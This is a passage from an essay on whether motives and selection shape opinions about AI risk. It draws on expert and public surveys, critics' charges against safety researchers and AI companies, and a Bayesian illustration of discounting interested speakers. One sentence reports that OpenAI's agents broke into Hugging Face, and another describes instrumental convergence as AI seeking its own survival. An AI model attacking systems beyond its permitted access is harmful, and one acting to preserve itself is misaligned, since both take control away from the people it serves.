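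Compared with academics, people in industry were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but less inclined to think that AGI was too distant to worry about or that safety work wasted time. If pay from AI companies made people complacent, we would expect people in industry to be more complacent on all three points. With only 18 people from industry, all these differences could easily be due to chance.

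The safety researchers' answers do differ from the others', even though there were only about ten of them. Most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so they may have shared teachers and friends as well as a profession. Their answers are what one would expect if interest drove belief, but also if people who already thought AI was dangerous went to work on making it safe.

Field found that the least concerned experts also knew least about the ideas behind the concern. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests explaining these ideas better. But an expert who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to read about it, so her lack of concern may have come first, as Bengio's did. She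 might also be avoiding the subject. Field measured concern and knowledge at the same time and couldn't tell which produced the other.

In one interview study, researchers at AI companies were more worried than academics about AI that does AI research, and so might improve itself faster and faster. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were largely academics. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do this research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles.

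Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of those who accepted through their publications on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations, so the figure of 20 in 25 doesn't represent the field. The reasons people gave are more informative. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, and that they had seen earlier doubts about AI's progress turn out to be wrong. An academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding over it. Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate what their systems will do because they have to impress investors, so each side could attribute the other's opinion to self-interest.

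### Expecting powerful AI

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

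These answers concern what AI will be able to do, and someone who expects it to make a Nobel-level discovery may think it will cure cancer or kill everyone. In the University College London survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Anthropic's survey therefore can't show whether working there makes people complacent about danger.

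A survey of 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 members of the public might show whether working at the company makes people overrate its product. Staff have a financial reason to expect a lot from AI, but they also see more of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Employees who were simply talking up the product might have exaggerated its current abilities too, although people have less room for wishful thinking about something they can check than about a forecast for 2030.

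The staff also expect some unwelcome outcomes. They think AI will be able to do most of their own jobs, and those who expect it to do more also expect higher unemployment. The same pattern holds in the public sample. Owning shares may make this prospect easier for the staff to accept.

### Workers who expect AI to take their jobs

Most workers have no such shares and would lose their income if AI replaced them. In surveys of about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that those whose jobs were more exposed to AI were less confident of keeping them (*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*). If people simply denied unwelcome prospects, the most exposed workers should have been the most confident.

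Workers thought, on average, that they had a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. The estimate was 21% among people in occupations that AI could affect most and 16% among the rest. Among people with similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation, it was 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours a week of working with AI. More fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming and mathematics, and less fearful users for writing. Hartley and colleagues think that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do the central part of their job. Frightened workers might also use AI more to keep up.

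Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern among Claude users. People in the most exposed quarter of jobs mentioned a threat to their own job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. The evidence is rougher, because the company had Claude infer people's occupations and worries from what they happened to write, and Anthropic benefits if its product seems powerful. But Hartley and colleagues, who had other funding, got similar results.

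These findings are evidence against denial as a general rule, but exposed workers may still be underestimating their risk. Hartley and colleagues say that the fears are "not borne out", because they found no clear effect of AI on layoffs or job advertisements. It is early to say that. In March 2026 they first asked the question of workers who don't use AI at work, so the two years those workers were considering run until March 2028.

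Worry about jobs may also be a poor guide to how people think about extinction. On Mele's account, people are less prone to wishful thinking when a false belief would hurt them. A programmer who wrongly believes her job is safe may fail to save money or learn another skill, so she has a reason to judge the risk accurately. If an AI researcher wrongly believes that AI won't cause extinction, her belief has almost no effect on whether she survives, and it makes her work easier to enjoy.

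### Who goes into the field

A group's opinions also depend on who joins it and who leaves. Suppose 300 of 1,000 computer science students think AI is dangerous. Many of the worried students avoid the field, so only 30 of them become ordinary AI researchers, compared with 140 of the others. Another 30 worried students go into safety research, along with three of the others. In a survey, 18% of ordinary AI researchers and 91% of safety researchers would then say AI is dangerous, even though nobody had changed their mind or been influenced by their salary.

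People who fear AI could leave the field or join it to make it safer, so selection can make those in the field either less or more worried than other people. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in powerful AI often leave universities for the leading companies. This could explain why people at those companies expect faster progress, even if pay doesn't affect their views. Selection could also explain the fear of AI at Anthropic, given who founded the company.

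Selection also weakens the argument that the experts' opinions must be sound because they are experts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the risk of extinction much higher than did superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. One critic suggested in an online discussion that only people who already thought the risk was high became AI safety specialists. Another participant answered that forecasters who thought the risk was high might already have left to work on AI safety, which would leave a less worried group behind.

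To learn whether a job changes people's opinions or attracts people who already hold them, researchers would have to ask people what they think before they choose a career and again some years later. In the debating study, researchers did the equivalent by surveying debaters before they knew their side. None of these AI surveys did this. People also chose whether to answer them. The University College London team got completed surveys from fewer than one in ten of the people it contacted, and about one in ten answered Field's.

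### The case against those who warn

Someone whose career consists of warning about AI has a motive to see danger, as does a safety officer who would lose her job over a missed hazard. Critics of AI safety have described several such motives.

One motive for believing that AI is dangerous is the wish to matter. A mathematician who had considered a career in AI safety, then gave up the idea, described feeling this. The mathematician's skills already offered money, enjoyment and respect, so "the only thing left for me to desire is cosmic significance", which preventing extinction would have supplied. The mathematician called this "fertile ground for motivated reasoning", and also blamed language that makes software sound as if it had intentions. The arguments for danger no longer seemed convincing to the mathematician once they were reworded to describe programs instead of minds.

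This is an honest account of a motive that probably affects other people too. But people who build AI can satisfy the same wish by believing they will cure every disease or create a successor to humanity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and calling them programs doesn't make the attack harmless. Changing the words is still a useful way to test arguments that depend on what an AI "wants".

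Group loyalty could have a similar effect. In the forecasting tournament, 42% of the AI specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members regard extinction from AI as one of the world's most urgent problems. Someone whose friends and colleagues all think so has a social reason to agree, though she may have joined because she already did. Academics who fear looking like crackpots face the opposite pressure.

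In the discussion of the tournament, one critic wrote that safety researchers have "a giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate. Another participant replied that AI safety would not make a list of the thousand best careers for getting rich and famous. The critic answered that the researchers' jobs and standing depended entirely on the risk being high. This is a fair point, because even a modest salary can influence someone who depends on it. A third participant objected that the explanation was too easy to reverse, since AI developers profit from playing down the risk. The same explanation would also apply equally well to people who study nuclear war or climate change, which are real dangers.

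A related charge is that experts become famous by describing the most dramatic future, so the public hears from the ones who exaggerate. That may be true of some of them, but dramatic promises about AI attract attention too. The charge also can't explain why Bengio and Hinton warn about AI, since both were famous long before they started.

Critics accuse AI companies that warn about risk of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve itself. If AI seems terrifying, governments may impose requirements that only the largest companies can afford. LeCun makes a version of this argument. The charge is more plausible against Anthropic than against an academic, because Anthropic both warns about the technology and sells it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity and now worth $1 trillion,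 so its warnings have evidently not prevented it from succeeding commercially.

To assess the charge, outsiders can look at which rules a company supports. In the autumn of 2026, a bill that Anthropic had drafted was leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. The criticism carries weight because Mowshowitz himself thinks the technical problems of AI safety remain unsolved. Any large AI company would benefit if a single weak federal law replaced many state ones. But a company that believed in the danger might also prefer convenient rules. The draft is therefore some evidence that interest influenced Anthropic's policy, but very little evidence that Anthropic invented the danger.

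### How much to discount a speaker

A debunking argument is a claim that a belief deserves less trust because of how someone came to hold it. Such an argument can show that a person's opinion is poor evidence, but not that it is false. A stopped clock is no guide to the time, so you can't conclude from it that the real time is earlier than its hands show.

How much to discount an opinion depends on how likely the speaker would have been to express it if the truth were otherwise. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 20% chance that the sweetener is dangerous, and then hears someone's opinion of it. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be

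0.2 × D / (0.2 × D + 0.8 × S)

Here D is the chance that the speaker would express this opinion if the sweetener were dangerous, and S is the chance if it were safe. The company's head of safety would almost certainly reassure the public either way, say 95% of the time if the sweetener were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. After hearing this reassurance, the shopper should lower her estimate of the chance that the sweetener is dangerous from 20% to about 19%.

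The table compares her with a toxicologist who has no stake in the sweetener and with a campaigner who raises money by warning about food additives. For simplicity, each either reassures or warns.

| Speaker | Opinion | Chance of it if dangerous | Chance of it if safe | Shopper's new estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | "It is safe" | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| Head of safety | "It is dangerous" | 10% | 5% | 33% |
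| Toxicologist | "It is safe" | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| Toxicologist | "It is dangerous" | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Campaigner | "It is dangerous" | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Campaigner | "It is safe" | 5% | 10% | 11% |

The shopper learns almost nothing when the head of safety reassures her or the campaigner warns her. But she should not conclude the opposite of what they say. Some people become more afraid when a company reassures them, which would make sense only if the company were more likely to reassure them when the product was dangerous.

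She learns more when either of them speaks against her own interest. Even so, a warning from the head of safety raises the estimate only to 33%, while the toxicologist's raises it to 67%. The weight of a warning against interest depends on how rarely the speaker would give it if there were no danger, though people often treat such a warning as close to proof. If the head of safety would warn the public about a safe sweetener only 0.5% of the time, her warning would raise the estimate to 83%. If she were as likely to warn about a safe sweetener as a dangerous one, perhaps because warnings brought publicity, the estimate should stay at 20%.

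The main disagreement about warnings from AI companies is over these two chances. People who think such warnings drive away customers and invite regulation should take them seriously, while people who think they advertise the product's power or help keep out competitors should largely ignore them. Resignations like Coxon's are easier to assess because he gave up shares to speak.

Agreement among many speakers can also mislead if their opinions come from the same source. If ten people like the head of safety had independently reached reassuring opinions, the shopper's estimate should fall to about 13%. If all ten were repeating the company's press office, it should stay at 19%. The same goes for ten AI safety researchers who learned their arguments on the same course.

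This arithmetic applies to opinions that listeners have to take on trust. When a speaker gives an argument, listeners can check it, so her motives matter much less. A campaigner who publishes a sound feeding study has shown that the sweetener harms rats, even if she hoped it would. Her motives are still a reason to look for studies she left out.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They made no claims about anyone's motives. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover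 from its failures. Wishes could easily influence forecasts like these, but new evidence could also show which of the two is right without anyone having to establish their motives.
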